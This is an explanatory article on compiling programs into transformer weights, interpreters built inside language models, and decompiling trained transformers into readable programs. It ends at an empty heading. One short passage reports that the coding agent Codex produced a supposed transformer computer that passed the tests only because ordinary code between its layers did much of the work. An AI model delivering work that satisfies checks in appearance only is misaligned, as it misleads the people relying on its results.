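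Often the program can be rewritten in a way that uses fewer resources. Weiss and colleagues used a combined selector to sort lists with repeated numbers. Tracr's version instead adds a small multiple of each number's index to the number. Adding a tenth of the index turns 2, 1, 2 into 2.0, 1.1, 2.2, which the simple sorting program can handle. With changes like this, Lindner and colleagues compiled programs for all the tasks that Weiss and colleagues described.

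The remaining limits are harder to avoid. RASP programs produce definite answers, while language models produce probabilities, and many of their parts only make some tokens slightly more or less likely. Compiled models are also sparse and oversized for what they do, partly because a lookup table for a function of several variables needs an entry for every combination of values. Lindner and colleagues thought that better compilers could fix many of these problems, but that compiled models would always be simpler than real ones. *The New Compiler Stack*, a 2026 survey, describes the purpose of this kind of compiling as understanding what transformers can do, not running software.

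### ALTA: loops and sparse rules

*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a language and compiler that remove two of these limits. ALTA programs can contain loops, because the compiled transformer applies the same attention and MLP weights repeatedly. The number of repetitions can depend on the input, and a program can specify when to stop.

Their program for parity works from left to right. Each position starts with its own bit as its `parity` value, and only the first position counts as done. In every layer, two attention heads fetch the `parity` and `done` values of the position to the left. If the left neighbor is done and the current position is not, the MLP combines the two parity values and marks the current position as done. For the input 1, 0, 1, this takes two layers:

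| | position 0 | position 1 | position 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 1, done | 0 | 1 |
| **After layer 1** | 1, done | 1, done | 1 |
| **After layer 2** | 1, done | 1, done | 0, done |

The last value is 0 because the input contains an even number of 1s. An input of length N takes N − 1 layers. C-RASP has no program for parity in general, but it describes transformers with a fixed number of layers. ALTA avoids this limitation by letting the number of layers grow with the input.

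ALTA also replaces Tracr's lookup tables with a list of rules. One rule in the parity program changes `parity` to 1 if the current `done` and `parity` are both 0 and the left neighbor's `done` and `parity` are both 1. A single MLP unit can check this rule by adding up the dimensions that stand for the four conditions and subtracting 3, which gives 1 if all four hold and 0 or less otherwise. The MLP's second matrix then subtracts 1 from the dimension for the old `parity` value and adds 1 to the dimension for the new one. The whole parity program needs seven rules.

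The savings are much larger in bigger programs. Checking whether five letters form one of 1,000 known words would take nearly 12 million entries (26⁵) in a full lookup table, but only 1,000 rules in a list.

This let Shaw and colleagues compile programs that would be impractical in Tracr. Their addition program takes N + 2 layers, where N is the number of digits in the larger number, and the compiled network correctly added every sampled pair of numbers with up to 50 digits. They also wrote a program for SCAN, a benchmark for translating commands such as "jump twice" into actions such as JUMP JUMP. SCAN tests whether a model that has learned from some combinations of words can handle new ones, and transformers often do badly on it. The ALTA program parses the command into a tree, then walks through the tree to write the actions. The compiled transformer solved every example. Its variables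 have more than 10⁶⁰ possible combinations of values, but its MLP has fewer than 2,000 hidden units. However, it needs many layers, up to 512 for the longest examples.

To test whether training finds these programs, Shaw and colleagues trained transformers to compute parity on inputs of up to 20 bits, then tested them on inputs of 21 to 40 bits. The networks could often handle longer inputs, but not inputs with more 1s than they had seen in training. This would be expected of a network that had learned a different program, which counts all the 1s in one layer and then looks up whether the total is odd or even. Such a network would fail on twenty-one 1s because training on inputs with at most twenty provides no information about that entry in the lookup table.

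They then trained the MLP on the intermediate values of the step-by-step program, with the rest of the network compiled. This worked at all tested lengths when the program referred to the left neighbor by its relative position. When the program used numbered positions, the network failed beyond length 20 because it had learned nothing about position 21. So these transformers could learn the loop when trained on each step, but they didn't learn it from the final answers. On SCAN, ordinary training also failed to find a solution that generalizes, even with 256 encoder and 256 decoder layers.

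These results complicate the idea that transformers learn the shortest program that fits the data. Once stripped of everything the training data didn't require, the step-by-step parity program had 7 rules and the counting program had 31. The trained networks behaved like the counting program, which needs only one layer, so the number of layers may matter more to training than the number of rules. A program's length also depends on the language it is written in, and length in a compiler's language may be a poor guide to which programs are learned easily by gradient descent.

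### Compiling a trained language model

Lindner and colleagues' doubts about compiling a full language model still look justified for programs that people write. In *LM2*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) instead trained a small language model and then compiled it. The model writes children's stories one character at a time, and they built it into Qwen3.5-0.8B, a larger conversational model. When a user asks for a story, the compiled layers generate it.

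The difficulty was to make the copy exact. Qwen's number format can represent every whole number from −256 to 256, but it has to round some larger ones. Chawla and Dhiman therefore restricted the story model during training. Each of its hidden units adds up whole numbers and turns on if the sum z reaches a threshold θ. Two ordinary MLP units can reproduce this exactly:

max(0, z − θ + 1) − max(0, z − θ)

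With a threshold of 3, a sum of 2 gives 0 − 0 = 0, a sum of 3 gives 1 − 0 = 1, and a sum of 5 gives 3 − 2 = 1. The design keeps the possible sums in a range narrow enough to avoid rounding.

In the tests, the compiled model wrote exactly the same characters as a separate copy of the story model. It produces one character per run of the network, while an earlier system that ran a story model on a compiled processor needed about 25,000 runs per character. But the compiled part uses 40 layers, and the combined model takes up 18.1 gigabytes, about eleven times what 0.8 billion weights need at two bytes each. The restrictions also made the story model worse at predicting text. It needed 1.145 bits per character, compared with 0.894 for an ordinary story model with only 260,000 parameters.

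Compiling can produce a language model of a kind, but this one is tiny and inefficient. Compiling also doesn't make it easier to understand, because the source was a trained network with 5.7 million non-zero weights, and no person wrote the procedure those weights carry out.

### Cajal: compiling part of a network

Tracr and ALTA need a program for the whole task. This rules out most uses of neural networks, such as recognising handwritten digits, because nobody knows how to write good programs for those tasks. The language Cajal allows a program to have *free variables*, gaps that a trained network can fill. A programmer might write "if the image shows a 1, return it; otherwise, turn it into a 1" and leave both the recognition and the transformation to training.

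Velez-Ginorio, Amin and colleagues (2025), in *Compiling to linear neurons*, introduced a small version of Cajal with true-or-false values, conditionals and functions. True becomes the vector (1, 0) and false becomes (0, 1). A function becomes a matrix whose first column is its output for true and whose second column is its output for false. "Not" is therefore

```
0 1
1 0
```

Two dimensions are necessary. If true were the number 2 and false the number 5, a function that always returns true would have to multiply both by the same number and get 2 each time, which is impossible.

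Cajal's rules generally require a program to use each variable exactly once. This guarantees that a matrix can represent the program. Using a variable twice can amount to multiplying it by itself, which a matrix can't do.

Conditionals needed special care. An ordinary "if" switches abruptly from one branch to the other, so gradient descent has no way to improve the part of the network that computes the condition. Cajal uses a mixture instead. If the condition is the vector (α₁, α₂), the output is

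α₁ × (result of "then") + α₂ × (result of "else")

When the condition is exactly (1, 0) or (0, 1), this is the same as an ordinary "if". During training, the condition might be (0.7, 0.3), which makes the output 70 per cent one branch and 30 per cent the other. A small change in the condition causes only a small change in the output, so the network can learn the condition.

Velez-Ginorio and colleagues proved that the compiler is correct. If a complete program evaluates to true, the compiled version produces the vector for true, not the vector for false, and vice versa. For a program with free variables, the theorem holds as long as those variables receive vectors that the compiler could have produced. It doesn't cover other vectors, such as (1.3, 4.7), that a trained network may supply. It also doesn't establish what the trained parts will learn, so Velez-Ginorio and colleagues ran experiments.

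In one experiment, researchers compared two networks on the task of returning images of a 1 unchanged and turning every other digit into a 1. Both had 627,200 trainable weights. The ordinary network learned to produce the same picture of a 1 for every input, while the network with a compiled conditional learned to return nearly identical copies of the 1s. The comparison favours Cajal, because the compiled network had a ready-made path for copying an image, which was the hardest part of the task. The compiled structure also helped the researchers find errors. When the network failed to return one particular 1, they checked the path that computes the condition and found that it had not recognised the digit, which looked rather like a 2. Adding a penalty for mistakes in the condition fixed the problem.

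A second experiment is better evidence that correct compiling matters. The networks had to tell whether two digits were both even or both odd. Networks with a correctly compiled program learned fastest. A network with the same general layout, but random trainable weights in place of the compiled conditional, did slightly worse, and an ordinary network did worst.

*Compiling to recurrent neurons* (2025) extends Cajal with natural numbers and repetition, so a program can, for example, blur an image a given number of times. *Compiling to transformers* (2026) applies the approach to transformers, again with a proof that the compiler is correct. In its main experiment, the researchers compiled a conditional-reverse program into an attention head and trained the transformer with gradient descent. The transformer learned to use the compiled program.

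Cajal's mixing rule suggests how a head could hold such a program. For three tokens, one attention pattern reverses the sequence and another leaves it as it is:

```
reverse    keep
0 0 1      1 0 0
0 1 0      0 1 0
1 0 0      0 0 1
```

A condition of (1, 0) gives the first pattern and (0, 1) gives the second. If the condition is a free variable, training only has to determine when to reverse, not how to do it.

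The resulting transformer is partly written and partly learned. A person can know in advance what one of its heads computes, but the rest is as hard to interpret as any trained network. The correctness proof covers only the written part, so testing is needed to determine whether the learned part uses it as intended.

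## Computers built inside transformers

Tracr and ALTA translate each program into its own set of weights. The alternative is to compile an interpreter once and give it each program as input, just as a laptop runs different applications on the same processor.

### Running SUBLEQ in a loop

The simplest language to interpret has only one instruction, SUBLEQ ("subtract and branch if less than or equal to zero"). Each instruction lists three addresses, a, b and c:

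```
mem[b] = mem[b] - mem[a]
if mem[b] <= 0: go to instruction c
otherwise:      go to the next instruction
```

Here `mem[a]` means the number at address a. Programmers can build the usual computer operations from this single instruction. To add 3 to 5, a program needs a spare memory cell containing 0. It first subtracts 3 from the spare cell, which leaves −3, and then subtracts −3 from 5, which leaves 8. The jumps make loops and decisions possible. With unlimited memory, SUBLEQ can express any computation that another computer can do.

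*Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput and colleagues, 2023) derives the weights of a transformer that runs SUBLEQ programs. Its input is a table with one column for each location. Some columns hold instructions, others hold memory, and a few serve as a scratchpad. The scratchpad includes the *program counter*, the address of the next instruction. Each pass through the network executes one instruction and produces the input for the next pass.

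Suppose the next instruction subtracts 3 from a cell that holds 0, and the numbers have four bits:

| Step | Layers | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| **Fetch the instruction** | 1 | A head finds the column that the program counter points to and copies a, b and c into the scratchpad. |
| **Fetch the data** | 1 | Two heads copy 0011 (3) and 0000 (0) into the scratchpad. |
| **Subtract** | 3 | MLPs flip the bits of 0011 to get 1100, add 1 to get 1101 (−3), and add this to 0000. |
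| **Write** | 1 | A head copies 1101 into the cell at address b. |
| **Branch** | 3 | MLPs detect that the result is not positive and set the program counter to c. |
| **Correct errors** | 1 | An MLP moves every slightly inaccurate bit back to its exact value. |

These steps add up to ten layers, the number in the published proof. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who co-wrote the proof, later gave the number as nine in *Can You Train a Computer?* (2026), and Shaw and colleagues also count nine.

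The heads find the right column by comparing addresses bit by bit. Each address is a list of bits, with −1 in place of 0, so position 5 (binary 101) becomes +1, −1, +1. Multiplying this list by itself entry by entry and adding the results gives 3. Multiplying it by the list for position 4 (+1, −1, −1) in the same way gives 1, and no other position scores higher than 1. If the weights make these scores large enough, softmax puts almost all the attention on the matching column. The last layer corrects the small errors that remain, which would otherwise build up over thousands of passes.

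A program ends with an instruction that subtracts 0 from −1 and jumps to itself if the result is not positive. The result is always −1, so the network repeats this instruction forever without changing anything.

A longer program needs more columns and usually more passes, but not more layers. Giannou and colleagues also designed a version that can replace subtraction with other functions, such as matrix multiplication. With 13 layers, this version can run a program that trains a small neural network by gradient descent, though with small approximation errors.

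Their SUBLEQ programs cannot rewrite their own instructions, because instructions and memory occupy separate columns. Shaw and colleagues used ALTA to compile an interpreter without this restriction, and it needs only three layers per instruction.

### Loom: 22 instructions in eight layers

SUBLEQ programs are tedious to write and slow to run. *Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) describes a looped transformer that implements 22 instructions, including addition, copying and several kinds of jump, in only eight layers.

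All 22 instructions share one subtraction circuit. An early layer prepares two numbers whose difference is the answer. To add b and c, it prepares b and −c. To copy c, it prepares c and 0, and to increase b by 1, it prepares b and −1. The subtraction takes one layer instead of three. Turkcan checked it on all 65,536 pairs of eight-bit numbers.

Loom comes with a compiler for a subset of the programming language C. The standard version has room for 928 instructions and 64 numbers. Its demonstrations include the game Snake, which takes 210 instructions, and a Sudoku solver, which takes 284 and runs on a version with more memory. All 111 of Turkcan's tests passed. Each pass through the transformer takes about 10 milliseconds on a gaming graphics card, so the 84 passes for one move in Snake would take about 0.8 seconds.

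Loom's network has 4.7 million weights, but 99.9 per cent of them are zero, and the rest take only 27 different values. Each non-zero weight has a known purpose. Programmers still sometimes have to account for how the transformer works. For example, the `FIND` instruction searches memory for a number and returns its address. If the number occurs twice, the attention head averages the two addresses, which produces an invalid address. The compiler doesn't check for this.

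### Percepta: memory as a growing list

Loom overwrites its memory, but a language model can't change tokens it has already written. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes an interpreter, built at the company Percepta, that works within this limit. It runs WebAssembly, a low-level language that compilers can translate C programs into. To add 3 and 5, the model writes tokens that record 3, then 5, then 8, along with notes on how each step changes the machine's state. It works out the current state by looking back at earlier tokens.

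The model is small, with seven layers and 36 dimensions, and its 18 heads have only two dimensions each. Two dimensions are enough to look up a value by its index. Suppose a token stores a value at index j. Its key is the pair (2j, −j²), and a head that wants index i uses the query (i, 1). The score is the sum of the products:

2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²

The score is highest when j equals i. For i = 3, the scores for indices 1 to 5 are 5, 8, 9, 8 and 5. The head uses hard attention instead of softmax, so it reads only from the index with the highest score.

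The two dimensions also make the lookup fast. An ordinary attention head compares its query with every earlier token, so generating each token takes longer as the text grows. But two-dimensional keys are points on a plane, and the key with the highest score is the point farthest in the direction of the query. If the software keeps track of the outermost points, it can find this key in a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the number of tokens, which is on the order of 20 steps for a million tokens.

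Percepta's *Field Notes* (2026) describe the result as running "arbitrary C programs for millions of steps". Tzamos reports more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor, and the model solved a famously hard Sudoku in under three minutes. Each instruction takes at most five tokens, so the model executes at least 6,000 instructions per second, which is fast for a transformer but far slower than the billions per second the processor can execute directly.

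Tzamos also suggests compiling programs directly into the weights, without an interpreter, as Tracr did. Percepta has released software for doing so.

### Qwenputer: a processor inside a language model

Agrawal's *Qwenputer* (2026) is the conversational model Qwen3.5-4B with a 32-bit processor compiled into its weights. Unlike Loom and Percepta's interpreter, it can hold a conversation. The processor uses RISC-V, a standard instruction set for real chips, and can run programs in C and MicroPython. Tom's Hardware's *AI model gets a 32-bit RISC-V CPU compiled directly into its weights* reports that it runs the video game *Doom*. Another project, dbreunig's *nesformer*, puts the processor of the NES game console into a Qwen3.5 model.

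According to OpenNET's *Qwenputer* (2026), the processor takes up 11 extra layers in front of Qwen's own and passes the official RISC-V tests. Its memory is in Gated DeltaNet, a type of layer that Qwen3.5 uses alongside attention and that keeps a table of numbers, updated at every token. Normally old entries fade and new ones blend into them. Chawla and Dhiman, who reuse Agrawal's compiler in their system LM2, explain how to turn this into exact storage by switching off the fading and making each write replace one row completely.

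Qwen outputs a calculation request in the format it learned for calling outside tools, and the compiled layers write the answer. Qwenputer scored between 97.5 and 100 per cent on sets of 40 arithmetic questions, according to PyTorchKR's *Qwenputer, Gated DeltaNet 상태를 RAM으로 취급하여 가중치에 RISC-V CPU를 넣은 실험적 모델* (2026). The ordinary Qwen with an external Python program scored between 95 and 100. A single mistake lowers the score by 2.5 points, so the two are about equally good.

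The main attraction is therefore that the calculation happens inside the model. PyTorchKR points out that Qwenputer still needs a separate program to load the processor's basic software into memory and hide the processor's intermediate tokens from Qwen's layers, so Agrawal's claim that it needs no external runtime or tools is not quite true. The combined model also takes up 18.8 gigabytes, compared with about 8 for 4 billion weights at two bytes each.

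### Running a language model on the compiled processor

Agrawal then built QwenPU, which adds a unit that calculates with whole lists of numbers. It can run a small story-writing model, stories260K, as a C program. An ordinary computer then runs Qwen, Qwen's compiled layers run a processor, and that processor runs another language model.

Each level adds to the cost. QwenPU needs about 53,000 Qwen tokens to produce one story token, which is about two characters long on average. LM2 avoids this by compiling the story model itself into the layers. The first two columns below use the same size of Qwen:

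| | QwenPU (4B) | LM2 (4B) | LM2 (0.8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen tokens per character** | about 25,000 | 1 | 1 |
| **Storage (gigabytes)** | 26.7 | about 56 | 18.1 |
| **Bits per character (lower is better)** | 0.894 | 1.132 | 1.145 |

Chawla and Dhiman estimate that QwenPU performs about six of the story model's weight operations per Qwen token, while LM2 performs about 1.26 million. The ratio of these counts doesn't give the systems' relative speed, because their layers differ in size and number. The comparison of quality is also imperfect, because Chawla and Dhiman measured 0.894 on the original stories260K, while QwenPU uses a copy with less precise weights.

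LM2 is also less flexible than an interpreter like QwenPU, because it can run only the network in its layers, while QwenPU can run any network that fits in its memory.

### Keeping the arithmetic exact

A computer has to be exact, but the number formats in language models round some numbers. Qwen's format, *bfloat16*, starts to round whole numbers above 256, so 257 becomes 256. An ordinary network can tolerate this, but a processor that reads from address 256 instead of 257 gets the wrong data.

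Giannou and colleagues avoid large numbers by storing each bit separately, as does Turkcan. An address among a million locations takes 20 entries of +1 or −1. Percepta's lookup puts more into each number. The correct index scores only 1 higher than its neighbors, while the scores grow with the square of the index. A 32-bit format is exact for every whole number only up to about 16.8 million, so rounding could erase this difference for indices above about 4,000. Such a design therefore needs a more precise format or some other safeguard.

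*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) shows that the problem also affects earlier theoretical results. Some proofs that transformers can simulate any computer rely on number formats that become more precise as the input grows. Rounding can break the designs in those proofs on short inputs, even with 32-bit numbers. Brösamle and Eckstein keep nearly all values at −1, 0 or 1, and calculate that their own design would work in bfloat16 for inputs of up to about 10³⁸ tokens. However, their network needs more layers and dimensions for longer computations.

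Chawla and Dhiman had a harder problem because their program was a trained network, and the sums in a trained network can easily exceed 256. They restricted training so that the highest and lowest possible sums of each hidden unit differ by at most 511. In the first layer, 24 inputs each contribute a whole number between −7 and 7, so the sum lies between −168 and 168. In the next two layers, every weight is −1, 0 or 1, with at most 500 non-zero weights per unit.

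The limit can be 511 instead of 256 because the compiler can measure either how far a sum is above a unit's threshold or how far it is below. Suppose the sum lies between −250 and 250 and the unit turns on at −100. Measuring above the threshold can give numbers as large as 351, which bfloat16 may round. Measuring below it gives at most 150, and is also enough to determine whether the sum has reached the threshold.

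The arithmetic is exact, but the stories are weak, and their characters become inconsistent within a few sentences. Chawla and Dhiman think the restrictions on training probably contribute to these problems, but they didn't test each restriction separately.

The connection between the two models is also less reliable than the compiled part. A separate program checks whether the user wants a story by putting the question to Qwen and comparing its scores for "yes" and "no". In a test with the 0.8B version, the program sent all 30 story requests to the story model, but it also sent 4 of 30 other requests there, including a question about the history of the Eiffel Tower.

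### A computer found by training

People or compilers chose the weights of all these interpreters. Gradient descent might not find such weights even though they exist. When Papailiopoulos first asked a student to train a SUBLEQ computer, the training didn't work.

Papailiopoulos returned to the problem with two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. With some guidance, Claude Code trained a standard transformer with six layers and 4.9 million parameters to simulate a computer with 32 memory cells, each holding a number from −128 to 127. Each training example showed the machine's state before and after a single instruction, so the network never saw a complete run of a program.

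The state consists of 33 numbers (the memory cells and the program counter), and only 2 of them change at each step. A network can therefore get 94 per cent of the numbers right by copying its input, without learning anything about SUBLEQ. To prevent this, errors in the changed positions were weighted 100 times as heavily as other errors during training.

The trained network was correct on all of about 3,700 new single steps. It then ran about 800 tests of multiplication, division, square roots and Fibonacci numbers, and got more than 99.5 per cent right. The longest correct run calculated the square root of 100 in 61 steps. The training data included individual steps from multiplication, so these programs were not completely unfamiliar. But the network had to chain the steps together by itself, and one wrong number could have made all the later steps wrong.

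Nearly all the errors were in copying. The network always calculated the changed numbers correctly, but occasionally it altered a memory cell that should have stayed the same. A run of 61 steps involves almost 1,900 such copies, so even a very rare copying error can make a run fail. A score of 99.5 per cent would be excellent for a language model, but a processor that failed on one program in 200 would be too unreliable to use.

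Claude Code had earlier hand-set the weights of a SUBLEQ transformer with only four layers. The transformer passed the same kinds of tests, which required 99 per cent accuracy. A version from Codex also passed, but it wasn't really a transformer, because ordinary program code between its layers did much of the computation. Passing the tests therefore didn't show whether a computer was learned, hand-built or partly fake.

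### The program is a separate question

Someone could account for every non-zero weight in Loom and still not know what it will do next. The standard version runs both Snake and a simple 3D shooting game with the same weights, and only the input differs.

Fully understanding the interpreter reveals some limits on the programs it can run. No program can give Loom a twenty-third instruction or more memory than its table has room for. That understanding also makes some guarantees possible. Tzamos writes of Percepta's Sudoku solver that "if the compiled solver is correct, the transformer's execution is correct as well". But an interpreter that works perfectly will still reproduce every mistake in the program it receives.

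Studying the interpreter alone can't settle what all its programs will do, so each program needs its own analysis, as software does on any other computer. For SUBLEQ with unlimited memory, no general method can determine whether a program will ever stop. Papailiopoulos's computer has only 32 memory cells, so such a method exists in principle, but those cells can hold about 10⁷⁷ different combinations of numbers, far too many to check one by one.

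In Loom, the program is a list of instructions that a person can read. Language models also follow instructions in their input to some extent. Giannou and colleagues mention an experiment in which models applied a method for adding large numbers, described in their prompt, to new examples. To the extent that a language model works this way, its weights alone don't determine which procedure it carries out. Its prompts are in ordinary language, which has no fixed list of instructions.

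## Decompiling ordinary trained transformers

A compiled transformer is built from a known program, but nobody writes a program for a trained transformer, so decompiling it means finding one. The first decompilers worked on networks that were easier to decompile.

### Earlier decompilers

Tracr can generate any number of pairs of programs and matching weights, which makes it possible to train one network to decompile others. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, compiled about 533,000 random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines and trained a transformer to read the weights and write the program. On 1,000 new programs, 26 per cent of its answers matched the original word for word, and 73 per cent gave the same outputs. In one case, the two programs differed only because one took the absolute value of a count and the other replaced negative values with zero,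 which made no difference because a count is never negative.

William Baker and a group led by Lauro Langosco also tried to recover RASP programs from Tracr's transformers. Bau Lab's *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* describes the Langosco group's decompilers as meta-models, which are networks that take another network's weights as input. Langosco's group also used meta-models to detect trojans (hidden malicious behaviour) in image models.

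These decompilers had an easier task than decompiling trained transformers, because the weights Tracr produces are mostly zeros in a regular arrangement, while trained weights are dense and look disordered. Thurnherr and Riesen's decompiler also had about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it decompiled, a ratio that would be impractical for large models.

MIPS, a method that Michaud and colleagues published in 2024, works on trained networks, but on recurrent ones. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and keeps a vector, its state, that it updates at each step. As Zhang, Bi and colleagues explain in *Weights to Code* (2026), MIPS approximates the continuous state with whole numbers and then searches for formulas that fit the updates. A network that tracks parity, for example, might reduce to the rule

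new state = state + bit − 2 × state × bit

which changes 0 to 1 and 1 to 0 whenever the bit is 1. Zhang and colleagues think superposition makes this kind of search hard in a transformer, because the entries of its vectors do not correspond to separate variables.

Huang and colleagues avoided this difficulty in their decompilation study. Their programs refer to tokens and positions instead of using the entries of the residual stream as variables, so the residual stream does not appear in the description.

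### D-RASP

The programs are written in D-RASP ("Decompiled RASP"), a dialect of RASP designed by Huang and colleagues. A program starts from two variables, `token` and `pos`, which hold the token and the position in one-hot form. D-RASP keeps RASP's `select`, `aggregate` and elementwise operations and adds `project`, which turns a variable into scores for the possible next tokens.

A selector in D-RASP holds scores instead of ones and zeros. Each `select` comes with a matrix A, and the score between a query at position i and a key at position s is

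q(i)ᵀ A k(s)

If both variables are one-hot, this formula looks up the entry of A in the row for the query's token and the column for the key's token. `aggregate` adds up any number of selectors, applies softmax and takes the weighted average over the current and earlier positions. D-RASP can therefore describe an attention head that reads more from some positions than from others, whereas the original RASP gives every selected position the same weight.

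Although D-RASP uses softmax, it is close to C-RASP, the counting dialect that predicts which tasks transformers generalise on. Huang and colleagues proved that the two define exactly the same functions if D-RASP rounds its results to a fixed number of bits, does not use `pos`, and uses only matrix entries that are minus infinity or the logarithm of a positive fraction. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so these entries make every attention weight a ratio of whole numbers, and comparing averages amounts to comparing counts.

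### An exact translation

The translation rests on one assumption, about layer normalisation. This operation subtracts the average of a vector's entries from each entry, then divides by the entries' standard deviation. The division mixes contributions that the translation must keep separate. Suppose the token contributes (1, −1) to the residual stream and the position contributes (3, −3). The sum is (4, −4), and normalising gives (1, −1). The token's share of this result depends on the size of the position's contribution.

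If the network divided by a fixed number instead, say 4, the token would always contribute (0.25, −0.25), whatever else was in the stream. Huang and colleagues assume that a fixed number can replace the standard deviation in every layer normalisation with hardly any effect on the outputs. They find the numbers by gradient descent. In support, they cite Baroni and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning can make trained language models meet this assumption with little loss of performance.

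Once layer normalisation is linear, everything in the transformer except softmax and the MLPs is linear, so sums can be multiplied out. At the start, the residual stream is the sum of a token part and a position part. An attention head compares the stream at one position with the stream at another, so its score splits into four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each term becomes a selector. The head's reading of the stream also splits into an average of tokens and an average of positions.

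This is the resulting program for a transformer with one layer and one head, without the matrices:

```
tok_tok = select(q=token, k=token)
tok_pos = select(q=token, k=pos)
pos_tok = select(q=pos,   k=token)
pos_pos = select(q=pos,   k=pos)
avg_tok = aggregate(all four selectors, token)
avg_pos = aggregate(all four selectors, pos)
mlp     = elementwise(token, pos, avg_tok, avg_pos)
out1    = project(token)
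out2    = project(pos)
out3    = project(avg_tok)
out4    = project(avg_pos)
out5    = project(mlp)
prediction = softmax(out1 + out2 + out3 + out4 + out5)
```

The matrix in the first line is the product of the embedding, query and key matrices. For a vocabulary of 26 letters and a few markers, it has about 30 rows and 30 columns, whether the residual stream has 16 dimensions or 256. A person can label every row and column with its letter or marker.

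In deeper networks, each variable stands for one path that information can take, such as "the token, through the second head of layer 1, then through the fourth head of layer 3". Huang and colleagues proved that the paths sum to the residual stream at every layer, so the program has the same outputs as the linearised transformer.

### Why the program gets so long

The translation is exact but useless to a reader, because the number of variables multiplies with every layer. In a network with four heads per layer, each head adds a new version of every existing variable, so the heads in each layer multiply the number of variables by five. Huang and colleagues also try to split each MLP into separate single-variable functions, which doubles the number. Every head then needs a selector for every pair of variables.

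| Layer | Variables before | Selectors in this layer | Variables after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 16 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 1,600 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 160,000 | 2,000 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 16,000,000 | 20,000 |

The translation of a one-layer network of this kind is 56 lines long. For a four-layer network, the translation is 16,201,616 lines long, and nearly all of those lines are selectors in the last layer.

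### Pruning

Most of these lines are unnecessary. To test whether a part of the program matters, Huang and colleagues replace its output with a constant and check whether the network's predictions change. The constant is the same for every input and position, so it carries no information about the input. They call this method *causal pruning* because it intervenes in the computation instead of only observing it.

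The method gives each connection a gate that mixes the real signal with the constant. It trains all the gates at once, because testing 16 million connections one at a time would be impractical. Training minimises the difference between the pruned and original networks' predictions, plus a penalty for every connection that remains.

It also never writes out the full program. The first stage prunes whole connections between heads, MLPs and the output, where each connection stands for many lines of the program. The second stage unfolds only the surviving connections into paths and prunes those. A third stage unfolds the attention scores into selectors and removes the ones that don't matter.

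A higher penalty gives a shorter program that usually resembles the network less. The researchers tried many penalties and measured each program's *match accuracy*, the share of inputs on which it makes the same predictions as the network. This measure is strict, because one different token anywhere in the answer counts as a mismatch. They counted a decompilation as successful if some program reached 90 per cent, and kept the shortest one that did.

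### Replacing matrices with named operations

A short program can still be hard to read if each line contains a matrix of arbitrary numbers. Huang and colleagues therefore try to replace each matrix with one from a small library of simple patterns. A matrix with large numbers on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere means "the key equals the query", and the same diagonal shifted by one means "the key is one less than the query". Other patterns give more weight to every second or third position, or to a particular marker. They keep a replacement if the match accuracy is at least 95 per cent of its previous value.

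A similar library for MLPs includes an operation that does nothing and one that turns a vector into one-hot form by keeping only its largest entry. If no operation in the library fits an MLP, the researchers feed it sample inputs and examine which tokens or attention scores it raises.

The libraries covered only 34 per cent of the `select` operations in the published programs, 30 per cent of the `project` operations and 19 per cent of the MLPs. The rest remain tables of numbers, which the method makes as sparse as it can and rounds to whole numbers, or functions that a person has to study through examples. A program's line count therefore understates how much there is to read. The sorting program has only five lines, but one of them contains a table with more than 22,000 entries.

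### Finding the most frequent character

One of the clearest programs came from a network that had learned to find the most frequent letter in a string. The input consists of a start marker, the string and a separator, after which the network has to output the letter. For "obro", the answer is o. The extracted program is:

```
freq       = aggregate(no selectors, token)
scores     = project(freq, same token)
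prediction = softmax(scores)
```

With no selectors, all attention scores are equal, so the first line gives every position the same weight. At the separator, it averages over six positions, so `freq` is 2/6 for o and 1/6 for b, r and each of the two markers. The second line multiplies each letter's frequency by 10,000 and ignores the markers. This gives o a score of about 3,333 and b and r about 1,667 each, so softmax gives almost all the probability to o.

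The program also explains why the network can handle longer strings. Averaging divides every count by the same number, so the most frequent letter still has the highest score. The scores get closer together as strings get longer, but in a string of 150 letters, a letter that appears once more than any other still scores about 66 points higher, which is more than enough for softmax to select it.

The 56-line and the 16,201,616-line translations both shrank to this program. One network had one layer and the other had four, but pruning removed everything in the deeper network that the shallow one lacked. One program matched its network on 99 per cent of inputs, and the other on 100 per cent. A much narrower network that had learned to find the more frequent of two bits also gave essentially the same program.

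### Copying a string of different tokens

Another network had learned to copy a list of numbers in which no number occurs twice. Its program has seven lines, and the library covered every matrix:

```
before     = select(q=pos, k=pos, key = query − 1)
prev       = aggregate(before, token)
match      = select(q=token, k=prev, key = query)
next       = aggregate(match, token)
scores     = project(next, same token)
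end_bias   = project(constant that favours the end marker)
prediction = softmax(scores + end_bias)
```

The first two lines store at each position the token that came just before it. The next two find the position whose stored token is the same as the current one, and fetch the token there. Suppose the list is 1, 3, 4, 2 and the network has already written 1 and 3:

| | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | separator | 1 | 3 |
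|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `prev` | start | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | separator | 1 |

The current token is 3. Only one position has 3 as its stored token, and that position holds a 4, so the network writes 4 next.

The two ends of the list need special treatment. At the separator, another rule finds the token that follows the start marker. After the final 2, the matching position holds the separator, which `scores` ignores, so `end_bias` makes the network write the end marker.

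Researchers call this mechanism an *induction head*. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that came after it. Earlier studies found such heads in real language models. Zhou and colleagues had predicted that a transformer would copy this way, and the decompiler recovered the mechanism without being set up to look for it. The program also shows why repeated tokens are a problem. If 3 occurred twice in the list, two positions would match and the head would average what it found at both.

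To copy lists in which only *pairs* of neighbouring tokens are unique, trained networks used an extended version of this algorithm. At one point in one network's training, its program added two selectors, one matching the current token and one matching the token before it. After further training, an MLP combined three tokens into a single variable, and one selector compared these combinations. The network had replaced one working method with another, with almost no change in accuracy.

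### Sorting and brackets

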